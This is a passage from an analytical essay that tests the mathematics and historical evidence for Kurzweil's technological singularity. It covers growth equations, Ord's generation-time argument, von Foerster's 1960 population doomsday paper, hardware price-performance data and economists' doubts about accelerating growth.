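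By October 2003, in Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, he had reduced the problem to the single equation at the start of this section. Any r above 1 gives a singularity, and bringing r closer to 1 only postpones it. Moravec then looked for something in between and tried this, where log is the natural logarithm:

dA/dt = A·(1 + log A)

The solution is exp(e^t − 1), a double exponential with no singularity. When he squared the factor in brackets, the singularity came back.

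Kurzweil used the equation for this middle case in his network model of knowledge and thought it was the plausible one. He, Moravec and Vinge discussed the mathematics in an exchange published in 2003 as *Singularity Math Trialogue*. The philosopher Ord (2026) reports in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Kurzweil preferred the logarithmic form because he believed double exponential growth was already visible in the long-run data, and because this form avoids infinity. Kurzweil found it "hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world.

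A finite world rules out the end of a hyperbola, but it also rules out the later part of a double exponential, which soon passes any physical limit. Both equations must therefore fail at some point, and the world's finiteness is no reason to prefer either as a description of the period before that.

Moravec and Kurzweil agreed that past data couldn't settle the matter, and a small calculation shows why. The hyperbola with r = 1.1 and k = 0.1 and the double exponential dA/dt = 0.1·A·(1 + 0.1·log A) both start at 1 and initially grow by 10% a year. In year 30 the hyperbola reaches 35 and the double exponential 33, and hardly any historical record of technology is good enough to tell them apart. In year 100 the double exponential reaches 29 million, while the hyperbola becomes infinite.

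### A general test for infinity

Ord's paper, published in August 2026, gives a test that works for any equation in which growth depends only on the present level. Write the equation as dA/dt = f(A), with f always positive. Climbing a small distance dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb all the way to infinity is:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A0 to ∞

If this total is finite, there is a singularity at that date; otherwise there is none. For f(A) = k·A^r with r above 1, the integral gives the formula for t* above. For f(A) = A·log A, the time to reach a level A grows like log(log A), which has no upper limit, so A grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every date. Multiplying f by log(log A) gives a triple exponential, which is also finite at every date, and more factors can be added in the same way.

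This leaves a class of growth that is faster than exponential but does not reach a singularity. Ord admits that the class looks very narrow, since economists already think r is unlikely to be exactly 1, and A·log A is only slightly above that case. But he thinks A·log A could arise naturally if its two factors have separate causes, as in a version of Kurzweil's network model with AI researchers in place of users.

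The integral in this test runs over every level up to infinity, so measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless we already know the form of the equation. A rising growth rate doesn't by itself imply a singularity. If some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would grow faster than exponentially but would still be finite at every future date.

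The apparent shape of growth also depends on how progress is measured. Chess programs have improved in roughly a straight line on the usual Elo scale, but Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, on which the same programs have improved exponentially. Switching to a logarithm can't remove a singularity, because when a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm, but some other changes of measure can. For example, engineers often rate machines by the average time between failures. If a machine became perfectly reliable, this number would go to infinity, but the machine's success rate would only have reached 100%. Ord concludes that some measures of AI could reach infinity without anything very dramatic happening.

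### The time round the loop

In equations like Moravec's, every improvement immediately speeds up further progress. In practice, someone has to design, build and test a new system before it can help to design the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and argues that it matters more than how much each cycle achieves.

If the generation time is fixed, a singularity is impossible, because only finitely many trips around the feedback loop can occur by any given date and each adds a finite amount. This holds even if each trip adds A², which would produce hyperbolic growth if the feedback were instantaneous but produces double exponential growth here. It also holds if the generation time shrinks but never falls below some positive minimum.

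A singularity requires the generation time to approach zero fast enough that infinitely many generations take a finite total time. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described such a case in 1985, and Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, calls it the most compelling argument for a singularity. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AIs take over the research that produces the doublings. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point computing speed would be infinite.

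Ord gives two examples to show how sharp the requirement is. If the nth trip takes 1/n years, the total time grows without limit, and there's no singularity even if each trip multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years, infinitely many trips fit into about 101 years, and A becomes infinite within that time even if the nth trip adds only 1/n to A.

He thinks it very unlikely that real generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but designing a better training process takes months, and developing a new way of making chips can take decades. The fastest loops also improve only a small part of the system, so they soon run out of things to improve while the rest stays the same. Growth would then normally be faster than exponential without ever reaching a singularity, a case that seemed unusual in the differential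 equations.

A minimum doubling time keeps computing speed from becoming infinite in a finite time, but growth can still be explosive. Suppose that in Solomonoff's example no doubling can take less than a month. The first five doublings take 46.5 months. After that, computing speed doubles every month, growing about 4,000-fold every year until something else stops it.

### Speed and limits

Comparing three curves over a century leads to the same conclusion. All three start at 1 and initially grow by 10% a year. The exponential is e^(0.1t), the hyperbola has r = 1.1, and the double exponential is exp(e^(0.1t) − 1), which is Moravec's middle case with time stretched tenfold.

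| Year | Exponential | Hyperbola | Double exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 9.3 | 600 |
| 50 | 148 | 1,024 | 10^64 |
| 90 | 8,100 | 10^10 | 10^3,519 |
| 100 | 22,000 | infinite | 10^9,565 |

In year 50 the hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, is at about 1,000, while the double exponential, which never reaches infinity, is at 10^64. The hyperbola overtakes it only in the last 10^−954 of a year before the singularity, which is too short a time for anything physical to happen. This double exponential is steep, and the gentler one in the earlier comparison stays below the hyperbola throughout. Knowing whether a curve has a singularity is therefore little help in predicting how high it will be at any date before then.

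The speed of growth and the level at which it stops are what matter to people living through it. If an intelligence explosion happens, Ord expects progress to start out exponential at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth is faster than exponential for a while. Once the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, and eventually it levels off.

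Machine intelligence might level off well below the greatest intelligence that physics allows. Silicon chips and neural networks have limits of their own, and a system can't learn a skill without suitable training data. On the other hand, the limits could be very far away. Hutter, an AI theorist, defines a singularity strictly as infinite change in a finite time and thinks the laws of physics probably forbid one. But he notes that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that turning the planet into the best possible computer would still transform the world beyond recognition.

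Even a constant speed-up could be hard to handle. If AI made research ten times faster and the shape of the curve stayed the same, a decade of progress would arrive every year. Ord thinks this alone would bring many of the dangers people associate with an explosion.

### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

The best-known attempt to predict the date of a mathematical singularity concerned human population. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They calculated that the population would become infinite on about that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

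Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down, as with fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster's group argued that people differ from flies because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger population forms a more effective coalition against nature, so the growth rate should rise with the number of people. They fitted an equation of the same form as the one at the start of this section to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best value of r was about 2.01, which gives:

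population = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The estimates typically differed from this curve by about 7%, a very good fit for data covering two millennia. On the curve, the population doubles roughly whenever the time left until doomsday halves. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that this meant doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

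The equation worked for about three decades, though its predictions were slightly too low. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms) reports that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to doomsday. After that, the population quickly fell behind the formula, which gives more than 25 billion people for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) puts the current population at about 8.3 billion and reports that the worry in dozens of countries is now that birth rates are too low.

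Population totals stayed close to the formula's curve for some twenty years after its central claim, that the growth rate would keep rising, had stopped being true. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s, at a little over 2% a year, just after the paper came out. Under the formula, it should have risen from 1.6% in 1965 to 2.7% in 1990, but by 1990 it had fallen below 2%. The totals stayed close to the curve only because growth in the 1960s had been faster than the formula predicted, and the resulting lead took years to disappear. Anyone who checked only the totals would have missed the theory's failure.

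The date was also far less certain than it looked. The paper gave a margin of 5.5 years either way, but that margin assumes that the equation is right and that the estimates of ancient populations are sound. *End of the world in 2026?*, an online tutorial with an adjustable curve, suggests trying a doomsday date around 2100 and a slightly different exponent, which together also fit the data reasonably well.

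Demographers objected at the time. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) quotes a news story in *Science* that mentions one of their complaints, that the population can't double in less than the nine months it takes to make a baby. This is a biological version of Ord's minimum generation time. It shows that the population could never have become infinite, but it would have been little help as a forecast, because the formula's doubling time doesn't fall below nine months until 2025, when the population would already be about 120 billion. The public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that the equation would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", but demonstrating it took more than thirty years.

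Population growth slowed, but not because of hunger or lack of space. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that von Foerster hadn't allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. In *1960*, an essay on von Foerster's equation, Alexander (2019) writes that more people had meant more inventions, which had in turn allowed more people. Slower population growth broke that loop and ended the prospect of a singularity. Alexander suggests that AI could restart the loop, because spending could then increase the number of researchers without population growth.

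Writing in *Science* in October 2026, the economist Javier Birchenall called the failure a cautionary tale about "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". The complex-systems researcher Rocha (2026) replied in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that Birchenall had taken a tongue-in-cheek paper seriously. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, says it was meant to show that one can't assume a complex system will keep behaving as it has, and to urge people to limit population growth before the planet's limits did.

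There is plenty of evidence that von Foerster was joking. The calculation gave an eleven-year range centered on late 2026, and he picked a Friday the 13th that was also his birthday. The paper also extended the curve back to a population of one, which placed the first human 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) said that he didn't really believe in infinite population. Yet he defended the paper with a straight face against its critics. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician, and finds from his archive that he once wrote a withering reply to a letter in *Science* before learning that the letter was a joke. MacEachern thinks von Foerster's exact intentions remain unclear.

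The case is useful despite the joke, because the data and the fit were real. Von Foerster's group had a plausible feedback loop, two thousand years of evidence and a curve that made good predictions for another thirty years. The curve was still wrong about the singularity, and the population diverged from it long before any physical limit came into play. Even one day before doomsday, the formula gives each person about two square meters of land. A feedback loop between technology and research might also end early because people decide to change it, as Altman hopes.

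### A singularity without infinity

Kurzweil uses "singularity" as a metaphor. In *The Six Epochs* he compares the future to the curve y = 1/x, which rises without limit as x approaches zero, and to a black hole, where gravity is infinite only at the center and finite anywhere someone could measure it. He thinks growth rates will be finite but so extreme that technology will appear to expand infinitely fast, at least to people who haven't enhanced their minds.

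The remaining claim is that the world will change faster than people can understand it. When that happens depends on the observer. People who merge with their technology, as Kurzweil expects, might never notice a break. The singularity would also be hard to date, even afterwards, because people fall behind in some subjects long before others. For example, nobody today can follow all of mathematics, but few would call that a singularity.

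The metaphorical claim could be true without any acceleration. Kurzweil imagines scientists who are a million times more intelligent than today's and think a million times faster, and estimates that they would make a century of progress in an hour. Unaided people couldn't keep up with that even if the pace never increased again. Growth can also accelerate for a long time without leaving anyone behind. By Kurzweil's own figures, computing grew at an accelerating rate throughout the twentieth century, yet people could still follow what was happening. The cases differ in whether growth produces minds that work much faster than ours. So if "singularity" is only a metaphor, premise 3 depends on premise 4, that AGI lies on the path, and a growth curve alone can't establish premise 3.

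## Has technology in fact been accelerating?

People who say that technology is accelerating may mean that computing gets cheaper exponentially, that the exponential rate itself increases, or that progress in general accelerates. Kurzweil believes all three and treats them as one phenomenon in his law, but the evidence is much better for some than for others. Computing has become exponentially cheaper for about a century. The rate of decline in cost also increased at some point in the twentieth century, but it hasn't increased since about 2000 and has probably fallen. The best-known evidence that progress in general is accelerating is a chart with a serious flaw, and the economic statistics are mostly evidence against acceleration.

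### How fast computing gets cheaper

On Kurzweil's fitted curve, the price-performance of computing (the computing speed that a dollar buys) was doubling every 0.9 years by 2023. Real hardware has improved at about half that pace or less. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), of the research group Epoch AI, studied 470 models of graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI work, released between 2006 and 2021. They found that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72). The doubling time was 2.07 years for the 26 models that researchers had used to train notable AI systems, though this difference wasn't statistically significant, and 2.95 years for the best-value chips of each month.

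Performance per dollar has improved somewhat faster since then. A newer analysis by Epoch AI covers 24 AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 and weights each one by how much buyers spent on it. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation, a doubling time of 1.7 years, with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Three years is a short period, though, and the growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year, which matches Kurzweil's rate, as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

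A longer comparison from the same analysis suggests that nothing unusual happened. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016, which is also a doubling about every 1.7 years. Kurzweil's curve rises about 770-fold over the same nine years.

The total computation that developers use to train AI systems has grown faster since 2010. It doubled roughly every two years from 1950 to 2010 and every five to six months after that, according to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025). The later rate is about 4.6-fold a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for only about 1.3-fold, and the remaining factor of about 3.5 came mostly from developers buying more chips and running them for longer.

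Investment in AI chips has grown enormously since 2010, but their price-performance still doubles about every two years. This is some evidence against Kurzweil's view that growing investment makes computing improve faster.

### Real chips and the projected level

Another way to test the curve is by its level, which requires deciding which calculations to count. Chips store numbers in formats of different lengths, from 64 bits down to 8 or fewer. Shorter formats are less precise, but arithmetic in them needs less circuitry and memory, so the same chip can do more of it. Neural networks tolerate imprecise numbers well, and Epoch AI, which keeps a database of more than 180 AI chips, notes that developers have been moving to shorter formats on hardware built for those formats.

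A chip's rated speed depends heavily on the number format. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at about 67 trillion calculations per second in the ordinary 32-bit format, 990 trillion in a 16-bit format and 1,980 trillion in an 8-bit format, about 30 times the 32-bit figure. The table uses Epoch AI's price data to convert these ratings into calculations per second for $1,000, and gives the year in which Kurzweil's curve passed each level. The curve's value for 2025 is 5 × 10^16.

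| Hardware on sale in 2025 | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Year on Kurzweil's curve |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 32-bit | 2.6 × 10^12 | 2011 |
| H100, 16-bit | 3.8 × 10^13 | 2015 |
| H100, 8-bit | 7.6 × 10^13 | 2016 |
| Average AI chip sold in late 2025, 8-bit | 1.8 × 10^14 | 2017 |
| Google's TPU v6e, 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^14 | 2018 |

Even the best of these is about 110 times below the curve, and the worst is 19,000 times below. Inflation has nearly doubled prices since 2000, so using that year's dollars would move the hardware about a year closer to the curve. But these prices are for chips alone, while Kurzweil's data were for whole computers.

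His distinction between neural-network calculations and conventional ones doesn't close the gap either. The 8-bit rows already cover the type of arithmetic that neural networks use. Lowering the curve by his factor of 100 to represent conventional computing still leaves the H100's 32-bit rating about 190 times too low.

In 2005, Kurzweil put the capacity of one human brain at 10^16 calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing in 2023. If the average AI chip keeps improving at the recent rate, $1,000 will buy 10^16 8-bit calculations per second in about 2035, or around 2040 at the slower rate that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found.

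The choice of number format can distort the measured growth rate as well as the level. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu cite a 2019 study by Bergal that found GPU price-performance doubled every 4.4 years for 32-bit calculations, every 3.0 years for 16-bit ones, and every 1.8 years for 16-bit calculations that combine a multiplication with an addition. They suspect that the last figure reflects a sample of only nine points. In their own data, the 16-bit trend was about the same as the 32-bit one.

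Epoch AI's newer analysis avoids the problem by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits in the format, so that two 8-bit calculations count as much as one 16-bit calculation. This may be too strict, because a user whose neural network works equally well with 8-bit numbers does get twice as many calculations for the money. But chip designers can't repeat this gain for long, because going from 32 bits to 16, 8 and then 4 leaves only two more halvings before the format is down to one bit.

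Kurzweil claimed in 2024 that a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005. The measured doubling time of 2.46 years gives only a 160-fold gain over those eighteen years. Much of the difference probably comes from comparing a general-purpose computer with a chip designed to multiply short numbers. That comparison gives a much higher figure, which includes a one-off gain from specialization.

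### Did the exponential ever speed up?

Kurzweil was right that computing improved faster late in the twentieth century than early in it. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested this with historical data on six measures: storage, bandwidth, computing speed, and the cost of each. The data cover technologies from punch cards to optical disks and from mechanical calculators to supercomputers, and five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. The researchers used only record-breaking values, so each series shows the best technology available at the time.

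They then fitted a family of curves with an adjustable shape parameter. The curve is exponential when the parameter is zero and hyperbolic when it is negative. The best-fitting value was negative for all six measures, and its difference from zero was statistically significant in each case. The resulting singularity dates were far too uncertain to be useful.

It's much less clear what kind of acceleration this was. Nagy and colleagues also tried Kurzweil's double exponential and a curve made of two ordinary exponentials joined at a break. The joined curve scored better than the hyperbola on five of the six measures, even after a penalty for its extra parameters, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola on four. The differences were too small to determine which curve was best.

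The choice matters a lot for the forecast, because a growth rate that had been rising smoothly should have kept rising, while a single rise, say when electronic computers replaced mechanical ones, gives no reason to expect another. The economist William Nordhaus, who assembled two centuries of data on computing, found a major break around the Second World War. Nagy and colleagues were wary of reading the breaks in their own curves as technological revolutions, because researchers who allow two trends in a theory can always add a third.

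The newer hardware data favor the break. In both smooth curves, doubling times keep shrinking after 2005, but GPU doubling times have been about two to three years, no shorter than most estimates for the second half of the twentieth century. GPUs are only one type of computer, so the comparison is imperfect. But the best-value chips, which most closely match the records that Nagy and colleagues used, improved more slowly than GPUs in general.

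Claims of faster-than-exponential trends outside computing are rare. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019) reports one in small arms over about 800 years, from bows to modern rifles. The energy of the arrows and bullets followed no such trend. The acceleration appears only in a composite measure. The study derived the formula for this measure from the same historical data while searching for a regular pattern, so the smooth curve is weaker evidence of acceleration than it looks.

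### Sixty-six other technologies

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) is the largest test of exponential progress outside computing. It uses cost records for 66 technologies, including chemicals, energy sources, household appliances, food and computer hardware. Costs fell by a statistically significant amount for 53 of them, and an exponential describes these falls reasonably well. So Kurzweil is right that exponential improvement is common, and MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* makes the same point. The many chemicals in Farmer and Lafond's data show that a product doesn't need to be digital to get exponentially cheaper. This counts against a suggestion in *The Second Machine Age*, a popular book that MIRI's paper cites, that batteries haven't improved exponentially because they are chemical devices and not digital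 ones.

The rates differ enormously, though. The table gives a selection, with halving times calculated from Farmer and Lafond's estimates.

| Technology | Change in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | −44% | 14 months |
| Transistors | −39% | 17 months |
| Solar panels | −10% | 7 years |
| Polystyrene | −6% | 12 years |
| Beer (Japan) | −3% | 23 years |
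| Milk (US) | −2% | 35 years |
| Nuclear electricity | +14% | none |

Only five of the 53 improving technologies halved in cost in less than two years. Four were electronic hardware and the other was DNA sequencing. The other 48 took more than five years. The price of coal has shown no long-term trend for 150 years. The sample probably overstates how fast technology as a whole improves, because Farmer and Lafond used whatever records were available, and people are more likely to keep good records of products that succeeded.

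They used these records to find out how well such trends predict the future. They put themselves in the position of a forecaster at each past date, estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes in cost, and projected it forward. This produced 8,212 forecasts to compare with what happened. Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift, so each year's surprise permanently shifts the path. The expected squared error then grows in proportion to:

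τ + τ²/m

Here τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ term comes from surprises that accumulate over the forecast period, and the τ² term, which dominates in the long run, comes from error in the estimated trend. With m = 5, the typical error is about nine times as large for a twenty-year forecast as for a one-year forecast. The real errors grew in this way but were larger than the simple model predicts, because a surprise in one year tends to carry over into the next. Farmer and Lafond added a correction for this.

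Their corrected formula, applied to transistors using all 37 yearly changes in the data, gives a central forecast that costs fall 22,000-fold in twenty years. The 95% range runs from about 600-fold to 800,000-fold, which means the date when transistors reach a given price is uncertain by about seven years either way. That's quite good for a twenty-year forecast, and it supports Kurzweil's belief that people can predict such trends, but it's far less precise than his curve. It also covers only the price of a component, which is much easier to predict than what people will do with it.

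If technological progress were generally accelerating, forecasts that project the recent pace would be too pessimistic. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to eleven years ahead. Beyond that, where they had less data, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

It's also unclear whether time itself drives these trends. According to Wright's law, an older alternative to Moore's, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy et al., 2013) found that the two laws predict almost equally well, because production of most of the goods studied grew exponentially, which makes the laws equivalent. Their predictions diverge if production levels off, because under Wright's law costs fall exponentially only while production grows exponentially. Once annual output stops growing, each doubling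 of cumulative production takes twice as long as the last, so costs fall more and more slowly.

### Milestones since the origin of life

Kurzweil's case for general acceleration rests largely on a chart of historical milestones in his 2005 book. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic. Two billion years separate the origin of life from the first complex cells, and fourteen separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

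The physicist Theodore Modis and other critics object that recent events are overrepresented because people remember them in more detail. This bias alone can produce the straight line. Suppose a historian lists events from 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and so on, because a year in each period seems half as interesting as a year in the next. Each gap is then half as long as the time since the earlier event, and the points fall on a perfect line. A historian with the same habits in the year 1500 would have drawn the same line, ending in 1500. The writer Kevin Kelly showed this in 2006 by redrawing Kurzweil's chart for earlier dates. The singularity always appeared to be happening at whichever date he chose.

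The chart also conflicts with Kurzweil's own claims. If the gaps between milestones shrink in proportion to the time before the present, milestones become infinitely frequent at the present. This is hyperbolic growth with a mathematical singularity on the day someone draws the chart, whereas Kurzweil prefers a double exponential and puts the singularity in 2045.

Kurzweil was accused of choosing convenient events, so he plotted fifteen lists compiled by others, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists gave much the same line. This is a good answer to that charge, but it doesn't answer the objection about recency, since all of these authors were looking back from roughly the same moment. A proper test would compare lists written in different centuries, or count only events that still seem important long afterwards.

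Modis had also reached a different conclusion from similar material in 2002, when he combined thirteen lists of milestones and judged that an S-curve fitted them better than an exponential. On that curve, the rate of change had already peaked and would decline. Neither conclusion is convincing, because both depend on what counts as a milestone.

Extending the chart runs into the same problem. If the time left until 2045 keeps shrinking by the same proportion as it did between the personal computer in 1976 and the web in 1990, the next milestones fall in about 2001, 2010, 2017 and 2023. Smartphones, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and ChatGPT can easily fill some of these dates, but it would have been just as easy to find milestones for a different set.

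*Life Before Earth* (2013), which extrapolates the growth of biological complexity, calls forecasts of a singularity flawed if they rely on trends within one technology, such as computing. It recommends broader indicators of how complex civilization is. It estimates that these grow about twenty times more slowly than most of the technologies that people consider critical.

### More researchers for every doubling

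Kurzweil's model assumes that discoveries don't get harder to make. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They compared the rate of progress in a field with the number of researchers working on it, which they estimated by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Because the doublings came at a steady pace, output per researcher fell by almost 7% a year, even though these researchers had the best computers in history to help them. Research productivity also declined in farming and medicine, and for the US economy as a whole they estimated that it halves every thirteen years.

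This is consistent with exponential growth in computing, but it changes the explanation. The growth continued because companies kept hiring more researchers. Another forty years at the same pace would take another 18-fold increase in researchers, to over 300 times as many as in the early 1970s. Feedback from better tools certainly helped, since companies would presumably have needed even more people without it, but it wasn't strong enough to sustain the growth by itself.

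*What Next?* (1999), an early survey of research goals for computing, described part of this pattern. Hardware was doubling every eighteen months, while the field's scientific literature took five years to double. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, similarly expects early gains in AI to come easily and later ones to be hard, and he cites Paul Allen's idea of a "complexity brake" on science. Acceleration could continue if AI systems became the additional researchers, which may well happen. But it would then depend on AI that can do research, and the historical trend can't be used as evidence that such AI is coming.

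### Why cheaper computing may not speed up everything else

In the appendix to his 2005 book, Kurzweil wrote that exponentially growing technology makes the economy grow exponentially, and that the economy "snaps back" to its trend after every recession. This is a fair description of the United States, but the growth is an ordinary exponential, with output per person rising by about 2% a year since 1870 and no lasting increase in the rate. Growth has accelerated over a much longer period, since living standards hardly rose for most of history, but that acceleration ended well before the computer age.

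Kurzweil acknowledges in his 2024 book that measured productivity growth has "actually slowed since the internet revolution in the 1990s" and calls this a great economic mystery, in a passage quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation's *kurzweilomics revisited*. He has long argued that official statistics miss much of the value of digital products, many of which are free. That is probably true, but statistics have always missed some of the benefit of new products, including antibiotics and electric light, so this explains a slowdown only if they now miss much more than before.

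In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015, Nordhaus proposed tests of whether information technology was about to make economic growth accelerate sharply. If computers and software can easily replace other inputs, above all human labor, then businesses should use more and more of them as they get cheaper, a growing share of income should go to the owners of capital, and productivity should grow faster and faster.

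Most of his tests came out negative. Productivity growth wasn't accelerating. Capital's share of income had risen, as the theory predicts, but so slowly that a singularity would still be about a century away. His data predate current AI systems, and a technology that suddenly became a good substitute for labor might not have left traces decades earlier. His tests are therefore better evidence against an acceleration already under way than against one that could start soon.

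The Australian economist John Quiggin reaches a similar conclusion from the demand for computing. In October 2026 he reposted his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, with a new introduction, as *The Singularity has been postponed*. He observes that people whose lives center on computers have seen extraordinary progress, while the pace elsewhere "has slowed to a crawl". His copy of the book took six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as it would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's time. A reader of the original post attributed the delay to publishing contracts rather than transport. Quiggin's evidence here is mostly anecdotal, and solar panels have become far cheaper since he wrote the review, but the productivity statistics are broadly consistent with his view.

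His main argument, which the original *Singularity draft review* (2005) sets out in full, is about the elasticity of demand for computing, or how much more computing people buy when the price falls. If the price halves and people buy exactly twice as much, the elasticity is one and total spending stays the same.

Suppose computing accounts for 1% of the economy and its price halves ten times. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, each halving raises the quantity bought by only 41%, so spending falls to one thirty-second of its original level after ten halvings. Computing is then almost free, and further improvements hardly matter to the economy. If the elasticity is 1.5, spending grows 32-fold instead. Computing becomes a large share of the economy, and overall growth begins to approach the speed of Moore's law.

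Quiggin argues that steady growth continues only if the elasticity stays very close to one, a condition he calls a knife-edge. In 2005 he thought the elasticity was a bit above one. His example of an industry going digital was communications, where productivity grew by 4 or 5% a year for decades and then by about 70% a year from around 1990. A few years of such growth across the whole economy would make most economic forecasts irrelevant, even if it fell short of Kurzweil's singularity.

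One reason to expect the elasticity to stay near one or fall below it is that in some problems, such as weather forecasting, each equal step in accuracy takes several times as much computing as the last. A thousandfold fall in the price of computing then brings only modest improvement. Neil Thompson and colleagues found this pattern in 2022 for weather prediction, protein folding, chess and Go, where exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains. The result depends partly on the measure, since the usual chess rating scale is itself logarithmic. For weather, however, people care about how many days ahead they can plan, which is a linear measure.

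In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, posted on 29 November 2026, Quiggin applies the argument to AI. If superintelligent agents arrive, he expects AI to grow so fast that it takes over the economy. Otherwise, it may transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others mostly as they are, in which case investors will lose most of the money they have put into data centers. He finds this second outcome slightly more plausible at the moment but says nobody can be sure. His argument shows that the price of computing isn't enough to predict the outcome, because the same fall in price is compatible with stagnation or explosive growth. It gives no reason to think that the elasticity must be low.

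### Does a new paradigm always arrive?

Premise 2, that growth will continue through any obstacle, has good support in computing. Kurzweil's five paradigms followed one another without a long interruption, and experts have repeatedly announced limits that turned out not to exist. For example, *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) mentions that an apparent slowdown in the optical equipment that prints circuits on chips proved temporary. It argues more generally that S-curves describe short stretches of a technology's history, while the long-run trend is exponential.

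The transition to three-dimensional computing that Kurzweil predicted for the 2010s has only partly happened. Manufacturers now stack memory chips and build transistors upwards from the surface, but AI still runs on silicon integrated circuits. When the speed of individual processors stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s, engineers put many processors on each chip, designed chips for particular tasks and used fewer bits to represent numbers. As Kurzweil expected, people found ways around the obstacle, but the growth was slower than his curve required.

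Four successful transitions aren't much evidence for a law. With no other information, a standard rule of thumb (Laplace's rule of succession) gives a fifth transition a 5/6 (83%) chance of success, and the next four only a 5/9 (56%) chance of all succeeding. Those figures don't account for the fact that Kurzweil chose computing as his example after it had succeeded. If each transition in any field had only a 50% chance of success, about four of 66 technologies would get through four in a row by luck. Someone who looked only at those four technologies might conclude that a law explained their unbroken record.

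Some fields have a worse record. Airliners went from propellers to jets, but their cruising speed stopped rising in the 1960s. The supersonic Concorde was the obvious next step, but airlines retired it in 2003. Nuclear reactors should have been the next paradigm for generating electricity, but in Farmer and Lafond's data their power became more expensive. Bess gives the example of a nuclear chain reaction, which doubles very quickly until it runs out of fuel or its own energy blows it apart. Gordon Moore himself is among the technologists who doubt the singularity, according to doc.surf's *technological singularity*.

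Kurzweil could answer that computing is special because computers help people design better computers, which isn't true of aircraft or power stations. The difference is real and may be why computing has done so well. But this answer makes the law a claim about one technology, and the philosopher Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that even the growth assumptions behind self-improving AI lack adequate support. Silicon will get a successor only if some particular device turns out to be better and cheap enough to manufacture, and the success of the transistor in the 1950s is very weak evidence that one will.

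## How Kurzweil dates AGI to 2029 and the singularity to 2045

Kurzweil gets both dates by comparing the price of computing with the computing power of the human brain. In remarks collected in *Ray Kurzweil*, he recalled that in 1999 he used his price-performance data to predict human-level AI by 2029. Stanford University then held a conference on the prediction. By his account, about 80% of the several hundred experts who came agreed that human-level AI would come, but thought it would take a hundred years.

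In 2002 Kurzweil summarized his reasoning for a public bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. The bet's web page, *Bet 1* (Kapor, 2002), prints both men's arguments. Kurzweil treated the question of when machines will have enough hardware to match the brain separately from the question of when people will know how to write the software. He thought the software was harder.

### Enough hardware for one brain

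Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's capacity is a multiplication:
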